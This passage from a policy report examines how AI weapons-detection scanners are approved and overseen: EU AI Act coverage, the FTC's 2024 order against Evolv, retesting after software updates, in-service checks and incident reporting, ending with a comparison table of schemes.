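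The listed high-risk uses include remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and several kinds of police decision, but not searching for the shape of a gun without identifying anyone. The education entry covers matters such as admissions, grading and cheating in exams, but not screening for weapons at school entrances. The high-risk duties therefore probably do not apply to a gateway or camera system that only looks for weapons, unless product law makes them apply. They could also apply if the vendor added face recognition to follow a suspect.

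That gap is odd from a safety point of view, because a false alarm can bring armed police whether or not the software identifies the person. For aviation security equipment that uses AI, the AI Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes approval rules. APIDS can therefore face similar requirements through aviation law, while the same software at a stadium entrance might face none.

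### The order against Evolv

Even if no authority checks a product before sale, a regulator can act against false claims afterwards. Evolv's scanners missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing, and the FTC sued the company two years later. On 5 December 2024, a magistrate judge signed the agreed order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

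The order covers claims about detection, false alarms, screening speed, labour costs, testing and the use of AI, among other subjects. Evolv must have evidence for a claim before making it, so after a software update, a test of the old version may no longer support a claim about the new one. The order applies to all of Evolv's products, including ones the company had not yet launched. It doesn't bind competitors, but the same consumer-protection law forbids them to deceive customers.

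Some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 also gained the right to cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice. Schools that cancelled would stop paying but get no refund. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more units, or deployed additional units more than 45 days after starting. Those schools presumably had a better chance to see how the scanners performed, though a large order is weak evidence of that.

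For ten years, Evolv must report certain corporate changes and create records of complaints and advertisements. FTC staff may pose as customers to check its compliance. The order includes no fine.

According to the FTC, all five commissioners voted to bring the case, but two disagreed about the right to cancel. The Supreme Court had held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the FTC was using allows only orders against present or future violations, not repayment for past ones. Ferguson thought the right to cancel was lawful because it only stopped future payments, but he called it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented from that part, arguing that it rewrote existing contracts and hardly qualified as an injunction.

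If Holyoak is right, the FTC could have used this route to correct Evolv's advertising but not to release schools from their contracts. Even if Ferguson is right, schools couldn't get back what they had already paid. A district therefore has good reason to negotiate its own right to cancel and get a refund if the detector fails an agreed test.

Evolv later reported that five of the 65 districts that received the offer asked to cancel. The others may have been satisfied, or they may have stayed to avoid finding and paying for a replacement. In February 2026, Evolv claimed to serve more than 1,300 school buildings, up from about 800 schools in the FTC's complaint, although the two counts may use different definitions. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports another 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026.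 These figures measure sales, not whether Evolv's advertising or detectors have improved.

### Keeping an approval valid when the product changes

A vendor can send new software to hundreds of venues in one night. The EU requires the hardware and software versions installed at airports to match the entry in the Union database, which prevents unchecked updates there. A manufacturer that wants to change a listed product can ask ECAC to assess the change. At ECAC's *15th information session for security equipment manufacturers* (2024), a specialist from the Dutch research organisation TNO explained how evaluators handle these requests.

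It is fairly easy to establish that a new cable doesn't affect detection, but much harder to establish this for a retrained classifier. One way to check is to run the old and new versions on the same stored scans and examine every weapon that only one of them detects. If the old version misses 50 of 1,000 weapons and the new one misses 45, the new version might have found 25 that the old one missed and missed 20 that the old one found. Testers would then check whether most of those 20 are the same kind of weapon.

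Retesting can be slow. The EU had set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for upgrading the algorithms that detect traces of chemicals. In February 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* noted that laboratories had not finished testing the new algorithms and that the deadline needed to be extended by at least a year. Airports may have to keep using an older algorithm in the meantime, even if the new one is better. Allowing untested updates would avoid this delay but could let a worse version into service.

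The SAFETY Act scheme takes a lighter approach to modifications. DHS discussed significant modifications when it issued its 2006 rule, and its *New Safety Act Application Kit* has a chapter on notifying the department of a modification. Neither gives a school the class-by-class test results it would need after an update.

Settings need control too, because a customer can change how a detector performs without new software. An authority could approve several sensitivity settings, but approving three would triple the 2,295 trials calculated earlier for five weapon classes. A vendor could reduce the testing by offering fewer settings and locking out the rest. The detector should log who changed a setting and when.

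The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to an AI medical device in advance. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which, under FDA guidance from December 2024, describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed methods.

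A plan for a weapons detector might let the vendor retrain its software on new images of gun parts. The vendor could release the retrained version only if the detection rate did not fall for any weapon class and the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. A new sensor, a claim about another class of weapon, or a move from stadiums to schools would need a new approval.

The authority would have to keep the test images from the vendor. Even then, a vendor that submitted 50 versions and released the one that scored best could gradually fit its software to the test. The authority could limit the number of attempts and replace some images each year. It would also need the power to add a newly discovered weapon to the test at once, because attackers could use that weapon before the vendor's next planned change.

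An approval can lapse even if the product hasn't changed, so a buyer should check the date on a certificate as well as the name. ECAC/EU performance standards expire, and EU states must then stop using equipment that meets only an expired standard, according to ECAC. SAFETY Act awards also have end dates. DHS's list of certified products includes an Analogic checkpoint CT scanner whose certification had an expiry date of 29 April 2025.

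### Checks while the detector is in use

An approved detector can still drift out of calibration, have a sensor fail or have its threshold changed. EU rules require routine testing of every piece of airport security equipment. A school could similarly test each gateway by passing a safe test object through it before students arrive.

One successful pass mainly shows that the gateway is switched on and working roughly as expected. Finding a partial loss of performance takes longer. Suppose a gateway normally detects a difficult test object 95% of the time, and a fault cuts this to 80%. If staff investigate whenever the gateway misses the object on at least four of 30 passes, they have an 88% chance of catching the fault and a 6% chance of investigating a gateway that has no fault. Thirty passes take six school weeks at one pass a day, or six school days at five a day.

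Alarm counts can reveal some problems sooner. With 1,000 entries a day and a normal alarm rate of 5%, a school would expect about 50 alarms a day. If entries were independent, the daily count would almost always fall between 29 and 71. A sudden drop to 15 could mean that somebody has lowered the sensitivity or that a sensor has failed, while a jump to 120 might follow a software update or a new model of school laptop. Real entries aren't independent, so the school should base its limits on counts from past days, not on this calculation alone. A normal count doesn't prove that the gateway still detects weapons, because a fault could affect the detection of knives without changing the number of alarms set off by laptops.

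Airports can also test screeners during ordinary work with *threat image projection*. The system inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The EU's aviation-security regulation has a chapter on the technique, according to the contents list in a copy published by the Isle of Man Government (2021). The technique also makes screeners see weapons more often, which may help because they tend to overlook rare targets. The pictures need replacing regularly, since screeners may come to recognise them.

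The method requires care when screeners see only the bags that software flags. Adding the picture to the image after the software has analysed it tests only the screener. Adding it beforehand tests both the screener and the software, but the software may detect flaws in the merged image instead of the weapon. Sending real test items through the scanner avoids this problem but takes more staff time.

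Camera systems could use inserted images to test remote reviewers in the same way. The venue would have to block test alerts from reaching teachers and police, because the test could otherwise cause the harm that the false-alarm procedure is meant to prevent.

Venues should report certain incidents to a central authority: weapons found after a detector missed them, weapons the detector flagged but a search missed, false alarms that brought police, and periods when staff switched the detector off. A school that sees a single failure might blame a guard, while an authority that receives the same report from 20 schools could suspect the product. The US has no national system for collecting such reports about weapons detectors in schools.

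An authority could act on such reports as the European Commission can under EU aviation law. If the Commission receives information that equipment no longer meets its standard, it can suspend the stamp without notice. During a suspension, airports can't install more units and can keep using existing ones only with extra safeguards where appropriate. If the Commission withdraws the stamp, airports must stop using the equipment. The Commission can restore the stamp once the equipment meets the standard again. Suspension with safeguards would suit a school entrance, where switching off a faulty gateway without adding bag searches could leave students less protected.

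The table compares what the schemes check. "No fixed test" means the scheme sets no test for that property, although an authority or venue may still consider it.

| Scheme | Misses | False alarms | Human review | Adversaries | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAC evaluation and EU Stamp | Laboratory test with an unpublished pass mark | Requirements unpublished | Separate rules for screeners | No published red-team results | Installed versions must match the listing |
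| SAFETY Act Designation | DHS weighs evidence of effectiveness; no fixed rate | No fixed limit | No fixed test | DHS considers changing threats; no fixed test | Notice of modifications; end date |
| SAFETY Act Certification | DHS judges performance against the seller's specifications | No fixed limit | No fixed test | No fixed test | Notice of modifications; end date |
| FTC order against Evolv | Claims need evidence; no minimum rate | Claims need evidence; no maximum rate | No fixed test | No fixed test | Evidence must support each new claim |
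| US state mandates and grants | No common test | No common test | No common test | No common test | No common rule |
| UK Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 | No equipment test | No limit | Venue's own procedures | Larger venues must reduce their vulnerability to terrorism | No equipment retest |
| EU AI Act, for detectors outside airports that identify nobody | Probably no high-risk duties | Probably no high-risk duties | Probably no high-risk duties | Probably no high-risk duties | Probably no high-risk duties |
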